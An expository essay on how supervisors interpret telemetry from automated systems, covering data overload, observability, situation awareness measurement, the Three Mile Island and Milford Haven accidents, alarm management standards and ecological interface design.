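# Telemetry and understanding in the monitoring of autonomous systems

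## What telemetry provides and what understanding requires

Telemetry consists of the measurements and event records that a system sends out or stores about its own state and actions. A power plant reports temperatures, pressures and valve positions to its control room. An airliner stores speeds, control inputs and autopilot modes in a flight recorder, and a driverless car logs what its sensors detect and how its software classifies it. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools, can leave a written record of every step. Engineers use telemetry to repair these systems, investigators use it to reconstruct accidents, and supervisors use it to decide whether to step in. A supervisor here is a person who watches an automated system and can correct or stop it, but does not operate it moment by moment.

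Supervisors make the most demanding use of telemetry because they must interpret it while events are still unfolding and they have other duties to attend to. An investigator can spend months on a few minutes of data and already knows how the events ended. A system can therefore record everything relevant to a failure while the people in charge of it do not notice that anything is wrong. Much of what researchers know about this gap comes from human factors research (the study of how people work with technical systems), particularly in control rooms, cockpits and operating theatres.

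### The data availability paradox

In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) describe what they call the data availability paradox. Technology makes more and more data available in principle, while people's ability to interpret the data has grown slowly or not at all. Everyone involved welcomes the extra access but finds it harder to pick out the data relevant to their work. The report quotes a 1983 remark by Joyce and Lapinski that "although all of the necessary data was physically available, it was not operationally effective". They say that some version of this remark appears in most accident investigations, though they offer this as a general observation, without a count.

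People can be very good at finding what matters in a mass of data. In August 1977, for example, the astronomer Jerry Ehman was reading a printout from a radio telescope in Ohio. It had a column for each of 50 frequency channels, with a new character every 12 seconds. Each character gave the signal strength in standard deviations above the background, with letters for values from 10 upwards. In one column Ehman found 6, E, Q, U, J, 5, which decodes to 6, 14, 26, 30, 19, 5, and he wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The signal rose and fell as it would if the earth's rotation had carried the telescope's beam past a fixed source in the sky. A reader who didn't know the code, the usual background level or the purpose of the search would see only scattered characters in the same printout, so whether it is informative depends on the reader as well as the data.

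Designers have explained data overload in three ways, each with its own remedy. One explanation is that the screen is too cluttered, so the designer should remove some of the data. Display guidelines from the 1980s even specified the best share of lit pixels, 18 percent in one case. Woods and colleagues consider this approach a failure because data removed from one screen usually end up on another, where the operator has to hunt for them, and in some situations the missing item is the one the operator needs. They cite a nuclear accident scenario that is hard to diagnose because the decisive reading is usually unimportant.

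Another explanation is workload. People receive more reports, messages or readings than they can examine in the time available, so software should examine some of them. This describes many jobs accurately, and the authors accept that automation is necessary. But they object that in aviation and anaesthesia, automation gave people new things to watch and new judgments to make, often at the busiest moments.

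The explanation they favour is that significance is hard to find when nobody can say beforehand which data will matter. A message that valve X is closed, for example, by itself indicates only the state of a component. To an operator who knows that the valve should be open in the present mode, it indicates a misalignment. If the valve lies on the path that feeds a reservoir, the plant may have lost the ability to refill that reservoir, and if refilling is under way, the message indicates a disturbance in progress. If another path is open, or the reservoir does not matter at the moment, the operator can reasonably ignore the message. Flight controllers for the Apollo 11 moon landing faced the same difficulty with the alarm codes of the landing craft's computer, and memorising what each code stood for was of limited help. They wrote themselves rules under which they could disregard certain alarms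 that appeared once, or that repeated while other indicators stayed normal, but a repeating alarm together with bad readings elsewhere could mean aborting the landing.

Filtering software has this problem too. In a shorter paper under the same title, Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002) pointed out that any program that ranks or hides data relies on a model of what is significant in which circumstances, and that outside trivial settings such a model is only approximate. It will work in the situations its designers considered and may fail in others. They concluded that machines should help people explore data and notice anomalies, and that designers should not count on the machine always being right. Filters may still be useful, but this argument shows why a good average record is weak evidence about the rare event for which a supervisor is there.

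### Two meanings of observability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering dynamic systems, has an exact criterion for when measurements are sufficient. A system is observable in this sense if an engineer can compute its full internal state from its outputs over time. For a linear system that moves in steps, let x(k) be the state at step k, a list of n numbers. The next state is x(k+1) = A x(k), where the matrix A describes how the system evolves, and the instruments deliver y(k) = C x(k), where the matrix C describes what they measure. If A and C are known, the successive readings are

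y(0) = C x(0), y(1) = CA x(0), y(2) = CA² x(0), and so on.

These are linear equations in the unknown starting state x(0). Stacking the rows of C, CA, and so on up to CA^(n−1) gives the observability matrix. The rank test checks whether this matrix has rank n, meaning n of its rows are linearly independent. If it does, the equations have exactly one solution. Further readings cannot raise the rank, because every higher power of A is a linear combination of the powers already present (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). Once x(0) is known, A determines every later state.

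For example, an object might move along a line at constant velocity while an instrument measures only its position. The state is the pair (position, velocity). With one unit of time per step, the new position is the old position plus the velocity, and the velocity stays the same, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The instrument measures only position, so C is the single row (1, 0), and CA = (1, 1). The observability matrix therefore has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its determinant is 1, so its rank is 2 and the system is observable. Two readings are enough to determine the state. If the readings are 100 and then 103, the velocity is 3 units per step, even though the instrument never measured it. If the instrument measured only velocity, C and CA would both be (0, 1). The rank would be 1, and no number of readings would determine the object's position.

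The rank test does not require anyone to do the subtraction. A screen that shows only the latest reading, 103, leaves the viewer to remember the 100, know that the difference matters and calculate it. The result also depends on the model. If the object brakes between the two readings, the subtraction gives its average speed over the interval, which may be well above its current speed. If each reading can be off by one unit, the computed velocity can be off by two, so an object moving at 3 may appear to move at anything from 1 to 5. When a system logs every state variable exactly, C is the identity matrix and the rank is n after a single reading, so the system passes the test even if nobody understands the log.

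Human factors researchers use "observability" differently, to mean the degree to which feedback lets a person see what a process is doing and where it is heading. Woods and colleagues connect it with the mental work of extracting meaning from data, and distinguish it from data availability, the mere presence of data somewhere in some form. They test a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. The short mode labels on airliner displays, for example, which indicate how the automatic flight system is configured, fail this test. The labels are correct and in plain view, yet a pilot complained that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

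A display with high observability, in the human-factors sense, might show the moving object with an arrow whose length is proportional to its velocity, a trail of its earlier positions, and a mark where it should be by now. These markings add no data to the record, but they spare viewers from doing the subtraction in their heads and let them notice a departure from the plan even when they aren't checking for one.

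### Mental models and situation awareness

A person who reads 100 and then 103 and concludes that the object will soon reach 106 is using a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves. Mica Endsley, then at Texas Tech University, described this process in two chapters of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, and her account became the dominant one in human factors. She defines situation awareness as a hierarchy of three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. Endsley later classified errors by the level at which they arise, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, a study of hospital incident reports, reproduces her classification. The table shows it alongside her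 example of a military pilot.

| Level | What the person achieves | Example | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives the relevant facts | The pilot sees three enemy aircraft and where they are | Data not available; data hard to detect; failure to look; misreading; forgetting |
| 2 | Grasps what the facts mean | Their spacing and location indicate what they are trying to do | No adequate mental model; the wrong mental model; too much reliance on default values |
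| 3 | Foresees what comes next | They are likely to attack in a particular way | No adequate mental model; carrying a present trend too far |

The first row puts two very different failures at the same level. "Data not available" is a fault in the telemetry or its delivery, whereas failure to look occurs when the person has the data in front of them. If a report says only that a crew made a level 1 error, readers can't tell which of the two occurred.

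Endsley bases her description of how mental models form on work by Holland and colleagues. A person learns rules for sorting things into categories and rules for how the things in each category change over time, and refines both as predictions come true or fail. In a loose parallel with control theory, the sorting rules relate the world to what the observer registers, as C does, and the rules of change describe how the world changes, as A does. But people also use default values, assuming a typical reading when the actual one is missing or unchecked. This lets experts act quickly without overloading working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information for a few seconds. It also means that an expert can be confident about a value that nobody has read.

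Much of an expert's decision takes place at this stage. Gary Klein studied commanders at the scene of fires and found that they recognised the kind of fire and responded accordingly, rarely comparing alternatives. Endsley generalises the finding, arguing that even the best-trained decision makers will decide wrongly if their picture of the situation is wrong. Attention limits that picture, since noticing more about some elements can mean noticing less about others, and stress tends to narrow attention further. Endsley expected automation to make awareness more important but also harder to maintain, because people who no longer handle the information themselves may lose track of it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

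### Measuring awareness with SAGAT

Endsley measures awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While an operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks questions, such as what altitude a given aircraft is flying at. The experimenter can then score each answer against the true values stored in the simulator's computer. The questions cover all three levels of awareness, and there are too many for operators to prepare for just a few. To write the questions, researchers must first analyze everything an operator in that job needs to know.

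With this method, answers might fade from memory during the questioning, and the interruption might change how people perform afterwards. Endsley tested both possibilities with former military fighter pilots in a simulator at the aircraft maker Northrop, where teams of two flew against teams of four. In the memory experiment, two groups of six pilots completed fifteen trials between them. Each trial had one freeze, after which the six pilots answered the questions in random order. Only ten of the 26 questions could be scored objectively, mainly because the simulator had not stored the true values for many of the others. Errors did not increase significantly on any of the ten as time passed after the freeze, over periods of up to five or six minutes. In the interruption experiment, 25 pilots flew trials with up to three freezes, each lasting between half a minute and two minutes, and 30 trials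 with none. The numbers of aircraft shot down and lost did not differ significantly between trials with and without freezes.

Both results are failures to find an effect, which is weaker than evidence that no effect exists. Endsley was cautious about the interruption finding and advised researchers to include some trials without freezes. In the memory finding, the pilots were answering questions about the situation throughout the pause, so the result does not show how much they would have remembered after other work.

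SAGAT can reveal things that cruder measures miss. A pilot may win a simulated fight by luck, or lose it through a poor decision despite full knowledge, so the outcome alone is a poor guide to what the pilot knew. Operators' ratings of their own awareness are little better, because operators cannot know what they have missed. Endsley suspects that such ratings mostly measure confidence. SAGAT's questions cover many separate facts, so they can reveal trade-offs. When Endsley tested a three-dimensional display, pilots knew more about the altitude of other aircraft but less about their distance and bearing. Questions about altitude alone would have made the display look like a plain improvement.

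A SAGAT score also cannot show whether an operator has enough awareness. Endsley acknowledged that no criterion for this existed, and in her view awareness makes good performance more likely without guaranteeing it. The method needs a simulation that can be stopped, so it cannot be applied to an accident that has already happened. Its questions also come from an analysis done in advance. If the significance of data depends on context, as Woods and his co-authors argue, those questions may leave out the fact that matters most in an unforeseen emergency. For that reason, Sarter and Woods, quoted in *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), thought it futile to try to determine the most important contents of situation awareness. This problem weakens any claim that a high score means an operator is ready for the unexpected more than it weakens comparisons between displays in known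 scenarios.

### The dispute over the concept

The concept of situation awareness spread quickly from the laboratory to accident investigation. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* recounts that Hartel, Smith and Prince reviewed more than 200 aviation mishaps and found that a lack of situation awareness was the leading causal factor. Critics object to the word "causal". In *Situation Awareness*, Flach (1995) accepted "situation awareness" as a description, because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters, but he called it "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when used as a cause. If investigators infer a lack of awareness only from the error, they cannot then use it to explain the error.

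In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized everyday explanations that replace one label with another, that no observation could refute, and that people stretch to situations they were never meant for. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to relax when automation works well. They recommended that researchers study characteristics of performance and put less weight on inferred states of mind. In 2015, Dekker added the ethical objection that saying someone "lost" situation awareness puts the blame on the person at the controls and leaves the design of the system unexamined.

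Endsley rejected this in the same journal issue. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary, she replied that situation awareness is a valid and distinct construct with a theory behind it, that it helps designers find what needs improving, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) reviewed the criticisms made over the years and attributed them to misreadings of her model.

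Whether an explanation based on awareness is circular depends on how that awareness was established. A SAGAT score is obtained before the outcome and independently of it. High scores could prove unrelated to good performance, so the theory can fail a test and the charge of circularity does not apply. After a crash there is no score, and investigators may be tempted to infer the crew's state of mind from the crash itself. Flach's warning applies fully to that inference. Investigators can still avoid circularity by asking more narrowly which fact the crew lacked, what evidence apart from the accident shows that they lacked it, and where that fact was at the time.

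A different objection concerns where awareness is found. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton and colleagues proposed studying it as a property of a whole working system, spread over people and their tools. An operator who relies on a screen to hold a number, or on a colleague to watch a gauge, may work well but do badly when an experimenter blanks the screen and asks for the number. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) recommend tracing the exchanges between people and equipment, which an observer can record without pausing the task.

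Their main example is a collision in June 2007 at a railway crossing near Kerang in Victoria, Australia. A truck drove into the path of a passenger train, and 11 passengers died and 15 people were injured. Official investigators ruled out the train, the truck, the road and the warning devices as causes, and wrote that the truck driver had not responded in time "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged him, and a jury acquitted him. Salmon and his co-authors found that reports of earlier near misses at the crossing had not travelled through the organisations responsible for it. The risk assessment tool had raised little concern, tight budgets had delayed full barriers, and physical features hid the approaching train. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train, so the default value in his mental model was an empty track.

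Salmon and colleagues are persuasive about where to look for an explanation of Kerang, but their vocabulary is less persuasive. They answer the charge of circularity by saying that the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property of such systems, and that it must be emergent because it does not reduce to individual minds. This explains no more than the answer it replaces. The explanation of Kerang is the particular messages that did not arrive and the particular things that nobody could see.

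Endsley had already defined a team's awareness in a 1994 chapter as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own duties require. If two people need a fact and only one knows it, the team falls short. This standard suits supervision well, because a fact known elsewhere in the organisation doesn't help a supervisor who has to press the stop button and hasn't heard it. The distributed approach is better for explaining how the fact failed to reach the supervisor.

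### Hindsight bias and four questions about any case

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to judge that it was foreseeable and that the signs of it were clear. It is the most serious source of error in cases where the important data were on record. Woods and colleagues note that anyone who knows the ending can specify exactly which data were needed, and so skips the task that the people involved faced, which was to find those data among all the rest. In their example from intelligence analysis, an opposition figure named Kabila unexpectedly emerged as leader of the rebels during the civil war in Zaire in 1997. Older facts about him, such as his ties to leaders in Uganda and Rwanda, became important only then, so an analyst who had passed over them earlier had not been careless.

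Suppose a certain valve message appears 40 times a year in a plant, and a serious fault follows it once. An investigator who starts from the fault and looks back finds the message, so the probability of the message given the fault is 1. The supervisor saw the message first, when the probability of a fault, calculated from the same log, was 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. The supervisor also had to judge other messages that had often been harmless before, and in an alarm flood messages arrive faster than anyone can read and act on them.

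Four questions help to keep the record apart from the understanding of it, in accidents and lesser incidents alike:

- **What was recorded?** In some cases the decisive measurement did not exist, or it was wrong. Those cases call for better sensors or logs, and they are no evidence that people fail to understand good data.
- **What was shown?** A value in a log file, on a secondary screen or in a list of hundreds is available, but it may have had little chance of reaching the supervisor in time.
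- **What did the supervisors believe?** Their picture of the situation determines which signals looked important to them and which looked like faults in the instruments.
- **What would have closed the gap?** The answer may be a sensor, a different display, training, more time, or a call from somebody who already knew.

Evidence about what people believed is usually the weakest. Voice recordings and actions taken at the time are better than later testimony, since people tend to tidy up their past thinking when they describe it, and their misperceptions fade from memory once they learn what happened. Proposed remedies carry the strongest risk of hindsight, because it is always possible to design an alarm for the accident that has just happened. A fair test measures how often the same alarm would have sounded on ordinary days and whether a supervisor who was not looking for that fault would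 have noticed it.

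## Three Mile Island, 1979, and the management of alarms

Early on 28 March 1979, the core of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks this as the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power history, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the operators had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one, and that their training, written procedures and control room had left them badly prepared.

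### How the reactor holds its water

Uranium fuel in the core heats water, which pumps circulate through steam generators. There it heats a separate supply of water, called feedwater, which boils into steam that drives a turbine. The water in the reactor loop is far hotter than 212°F and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure, normally about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi) at Three Mile Island. If the pressure falls far enough, the water boils inside the reactor.

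The pressurizer is a tank connected to this loop, with water in its lower part and a cushion of steam above. When the water in the loop warms and expands, it rises into the tank and compresses the steam. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high, and operators can close a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve sticks open. If the loop loses water, high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency core cooling system, can force in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The core needs water even after a shutdown, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and at first gives off about 6 percent of the heat that fission produced.

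Operators judged how much water the whole system held by the level in the pressurizer. Ignoring changes in density, the relation is

W = R − S + L,

where W is all the water in the system, R the volume of the loop outside the pressurizer, S the volume of any steam in that loop, and L the water in the pressurizer. Suppose R is 90 units and the pressurizer has room for 10. With no steam in the loop and L at 6, W is 96, and any rise in L means more water. If 20 units of steam then form in the loop and push water up until the pressurizer is full, L rises to 10 while W falls to 80. The gauge reads higher, yet the system has lost 16 units of water. In control theory's terms, the level supplies one equation with two unknowns, W and S. Pressure and temperature readings can reveal that the water is boiling, but not how much steam has formed.

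### The first hours of the accident

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The turbine shut down automatically. The reactor water heated up and expanded, and at 2,255 psi the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission. Pressure then fell, and at 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through it and through the let-down system, the piping that operators use to drain the loop.

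A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. The light was working correctly, but as the Kemeny Commission pointed out, it showed only that the closing signal had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

Another fault distracted them. Three emergency feedwater pumps had started, and an operator noted that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines kept the water from the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Operator Craig Faust found the valves closed and opened them eight minutes into the accident. The delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

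Meanwhile the pressurizer level was rising and the pressure was falling. Two minutes into the accident, the injection pumps started automatically. The operators had learned to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because pressure is harder to control without a cushion of steam. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had made him think too much water was being injected. At five and a half minutes the reactor water began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The level rose again, and the crew began draining water from the system, which was already losing water.

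More evidence of a leak followed. Hot water and steam from the relief valve flowed through a drain pipe, and one emergency procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled seeing about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time before the accident, with logged readings of about 198°F. Zewe also knew that the valve had opened once, so he expected the pipe to stay hot for a while. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks in the containment building. By 4:39 the operators, who still had not connected the water with the relief valve, had stopped the pumps emptying the sump because they did not want to send water of unknown origin out of the building.

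Soon after 5:00 the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. Fearing damage to the pumps and pipes, the operators switched off two at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, which ended the forced flow through the core. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who had arrived at about 4:45, had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure, and the crew had not encountered this combination in simulator training.

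The leak ended at 6:22, when the operators closed the block valve. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had asked during a telephone conference whether it was shut. His question may have prompted them to close it, but Frederick credited a supervisor from the next shift, and also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. When they closed the valve, the top of the core was already out of the water. The operators did not restore a sustained, strong flow of injection water until 8:26, and the water probably took until about 10:30 to cover the core again.

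Damage to the fuel had also produced hydrogen, which exploded in the containment building at 1:50 that afternoon. People in the control room heard a thud, and a strip chart recorded a pressure spike of 28 psi. Michael Ross, a supervisor who examined the chart within a minute or two, later explained that "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument malfunction. Staff did not recognise the explosion until late the next day.

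### What the instruments measured

The falling pressure, the drain pipe temperature, the water in the sump and the pressurizer level were all available to the crew. The pressurizer was full of water, as its level gauge showed, so a more accurate gauge would have changed nothing. Some later critics argued that the gauge must have been wrong, since electrical faults had tripped heaters in the pressurizer as if it were empty. Engineers who checked this found that nearly all these trips occurred while pumps were putting large amounts of water into the system, and that no proposed fault in the gauge could account for its readings.

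Other facts were missing from the telemetry. An archived edition of the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says that no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core, and that operators inferred it from the pressurizer. They also had no direct indication of the relief valve's position. The Kemeny Commission added that several instruments went off-scale during the accident because their makers had not designed them to follow an accident. Three Mile Island is therefore only partly a case of people failing to understand good data. The crew had enough evidence to diagnose a leak, but they could not tell from their instruments how much of the core was dry.

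The control room made that diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Faust remembered wanting to throw the alarm panel away because "it wasn't giving us any useful information". Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The computer printer that listed alarms in order fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. The best record came from a data recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. It was very useful to the investigators, but regulators did not require plants to have one.

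Others already had the knowledge that the crew lacked. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection pumps. That reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An official at the regulator and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also described the danger, but nobody passed the warnings to the companies running the plants.

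According to the Commission, the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the injection pumps alone. An instruction to keep injecting whenever pressure is low and the level is high might have saved the core, even with the same panel and missing instruments. Three people had identified the problem before the accident, so the case for that instruction does not rest on hindsight alone, though hindsight does make it look obvious.

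### Safety parameter displays

After the accident, *Task I.D*, the control room section of the NRC's action plan, called for a safety parameter display system. This screen brings together the few variables an operator needs to judge whether the plant is safe, such as those for core cooling and the integrity of the reactor's coolant system. The operator can compare pressure and temperature side by side instead of walking around the panels to read scattered indicators. Regulators separately ordered plants with pressurized water reactors to install instruments that detect the liquid level in the reactor, which filled the most serious gap in the measurements.

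NRC staff treated the display as urgent and held that progress on other projects should not delay it. But when they evaluated the displays at 57 reactor units, a large percentage did not meet the requirements. The agency responded in 1989 with a letter to plant owners that described acceptable designs and common faults. Putting the important variables on one screen does not guarantee that the screen is usable. Researchers in ecological interface design later went further and built displays around the physical constraints of a process.

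The agency also considered a system to show which safety equipment was bypassed or out of service, which could have helped with errors like the closed feedwater valves. Its analysts assumed the system would reduce operator error by about 2 percent on average. They estimated that it would cost $48.6 million and avoid roughly 12,000 man-rem of radiation exposure (one man-rem is a dose of one rem to one person), or about $4,000 per man-rem. They acknowledged that this estimate could be far off because the 2 percent was so uncertain. The agency gave the idea medium priority and imposed no new requirement. It also ended a separate study of lights and alarms without a new requirement, although every plant still had to review the design of its control room.

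### The Milford Haven explosion

The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, did more than any other case to establish alarm management as a discipline. On the morning of 24 July, lightning disrupted the refinery. Operators kept one unit running, a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the disruption began, a corroded pipe in the flare system broke, and around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

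*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes besides the valve. Maintenance of the plant and its instruments was inadequate, and engineers had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff had also kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. In the control room, the graphics did not give operators the overview of the process they needed, and too many alarms made their response less effective.

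The valve indication was the reverse of the one at Three Mile Island, where operators believed that an open valve was closed. At the refinery, however, simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. If 50 tonnes an hour enter a vessel and 10 leave it, the vessel gains 40 tonnes an hour, whatever the valve indicator shows. The operators had no overview that showed these flows side by side, and alarms took up the time they might have used to work this out. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms.

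### Priorities, suppression and grouping

Two documents now guide most work on industrial alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association in Britain, first appeared in 1999. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation in the United States, followed in 2009. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must indicate an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. If a pump starts as planned, the event belongs in a log because the operator doesn't need to respond.

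Engineers apply this definition in a review called rationalisation. For every proposed alarm, they write down the likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. They delete the alarm if they cannot name an action, and otherwise set its priority by the severity of the consequence and the time available. A high tank level that could cause a spill in 30 minutes might have low priority, while the same level might have high priority if the spill could happen in three minutes. Engineers usually aim for about 80 percent of alarms to have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. At Milford Haven, 87 percent of the unit's alarms had high priority, so the priorities did little to help an operator choose among them.

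Suppression hides an alarm from the operator while it has no useful meaning. Control software can do this automatically, for example by silencing a low-flow alarm when someone has deliberately stopped the pump. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. A related technique stops alarms from switching on and off repeatedly. If waves in a tank push the reading back and forth across an alarm limit of 80 percent, the engineer can set the alarm to clear only below 78 percent, so that the waves trigger it once.

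Grouping combines alarms that share a cause. When a compressor stops, its flow, pressure and speed may all cross their limits within seconds. The system can show one alarm for the compressor and keep the others available underneath. It may also mark which alarm came first, since the first is often closest to the cause.

### Target rates and a worked example

Both documents set targets for each operator, because a total for the whole plant does not show how many alarms one person has to handle. Their main figures are similar.

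| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | One alarm per 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; one per 5 minutes is manageable; more than one per minute is very likely unacceptable | About one per 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; about two is the most an operator can manage |
| Upset or peak | Up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes should be manageable; more than 100 is excessive | No more than 10 in any 10 minutes; floods should take up less than 1 percent of the time |

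Under ISA-18.2, an alarm flood begins when one operator receives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in 10 minutes.

At Milford Haven, there were 275 alarms in 11 minutes, an average of 250 every 10 minutes. Split equally between two operators, that is 125 each, or one every 4.8 seconds. That rate is 12.5 times the threshold for an alarm flood. An operator who needs 10 seconds to read and acknowledge an alarm can handle at most 60 in 10 minutes, which leaves at least 65, even if the operator does nothing to control the plant. If both operators have to read every alarm, each has 250.

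Averages can conceal such a flood. If each operator receives about 138 of the 275 alarms and then none for the rest of two days, the average over the 288 ten-minute periods is about 0.5 alarms per period, well within the target. The flood fills roughly two of those periods, or 0.7 percent of the time, which also meets the target for time spent in flood. Only the peak count exceeds its limit. A plant that reports compliance through monthly averages may therefore have shown very little about how its alarms behave in an emergency.

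Measured alarm rates have often been far above the targets. In a cross-industry comparison from the 2000s that alarm engineers still cite, operators received an average of 6 alarms per 10 minutes in oil and gas, 9 in petrochemicals and 8 in power generation, with peaks of 220, 180 and 350. These figures suggest that serious overload was common when ISA-18.2 appeared, but they are too old to show how many plants meet the targets today. That would require current counts for each operator, including peaks during real upsets, from plants that were not selected for known alarm problems.

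### The risk of suppressing the wrong alarm

Woods and colleagues' objection to filtering software in general also applies to alarm suppression. The software's model of what matters may fail in the rare situations that operators are there to handle. Zewe explained that he discounted the drain pipe's high temperature because a relief valve had just opened and he expected the pipe to be hot. An engineer might reasonably have written the same inference into software, with a rule that silences the pipe's temperature alarm after the relief valve opens. The rule would have removed a useless alarm on most days, but on 28 March 1979 it would have hidden one of the clearest signs of the leak.

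Leaving every alarm active doesn't avoid the problem, since the temperature reading was available that morning and had no effect. A better rule would silence the alarm only for as long as the pipe normally takes to cool, then sound it again if the temperature was still high. The second alarm would be more informative than the first, because residual heat could no longer explain it. This works only if the engineers know how long cooling should take and have anticipated that a valve might stick open. For faults the engineers haven't foreseen, operators need a way to see which alarms are suppressed and check the underlying readings, and enough time between alarms to do so.

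## Ecological interface design and its experiments

Engineers can write an alarm rule only for a fault they have thought of. Ecological interface design is a method of building displays intended to also help operators handle faults that no one anticipated. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) proposed that a display should show the constraints that govern a process, such as the balance between water entering and leaving a tank, as well as each sensor's reading. Rasmussen worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, which had studied the reliability of nuclear plants since the 1960s.

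Reviews at Risø of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents suggested that the errors behind them arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated. Designers usually chose what to display by selecting a set of events, working out what an operator would need to know to diagnose each one, and putting that information on the panel. Operators could still lack the information they needed for an event outside the set.

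Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from the relations that hold among a plant's variables when it works. These relations follow from the plant's design and purpose, and a fault breaks at least one of them. An operator who can see the relations can therefore detect a fault that nobody predicted. This requires the display to include every variable in the broken relation. Since nobody knows in advance which relation will break, the display has to cover all the relations that matter to the plant's goals.

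### The abstraction hierarchy

Designers find these relations by describing the whole system several times, each time in different terms. Rasmussen called this set of descriptions an abstraction hierarchy. The number of levels depends on the system, and five have proved useful for industrial processes. The table shows these five levels for a tank that supplies hot water.

| Level | What it describes | In the hot-water tank |
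|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying enough water at 50°C |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Water and heat entering, staying in and leaving the tank |
| Generalized function | The basic functions of the plant | Filling, storing, heating and delivering |
| Physical function | The components, their characteristics and their connections | The pump, heater, valves and pipes |
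| Physical form | The appearance and location of the components | A heater at the base of the tank, with the outlet valve beside it |

Moving up the table explains the purpose of something, and moving down explains how the plant achieves it. The heater is there to heat the water, which adds energy to the tank and so keeps the supply at 50°C. These links shorten the search for a fault. For example, someone repairing a television can first establish that the power supply has failed, then examine only the components that serve it. Conventional control room screens mostly show the state of components and a few important variables, so operators have to work out the flows of mass and energy themselves.

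### Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour

Rasmussen also distinguished three ways people control a system. In skill-based behaviour they act smoothly without deliberating, as a practised driver steers. In rule-based behaviour they respond to a familiar cue with a familiar action. In knowledge-based behaviour they reason about how the system works, which is slow and laborious but lets them handle new situations.

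People tend to avoid laborious analytical thinking, often with good reason. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers varied over ten times as much because some made extreme errors.

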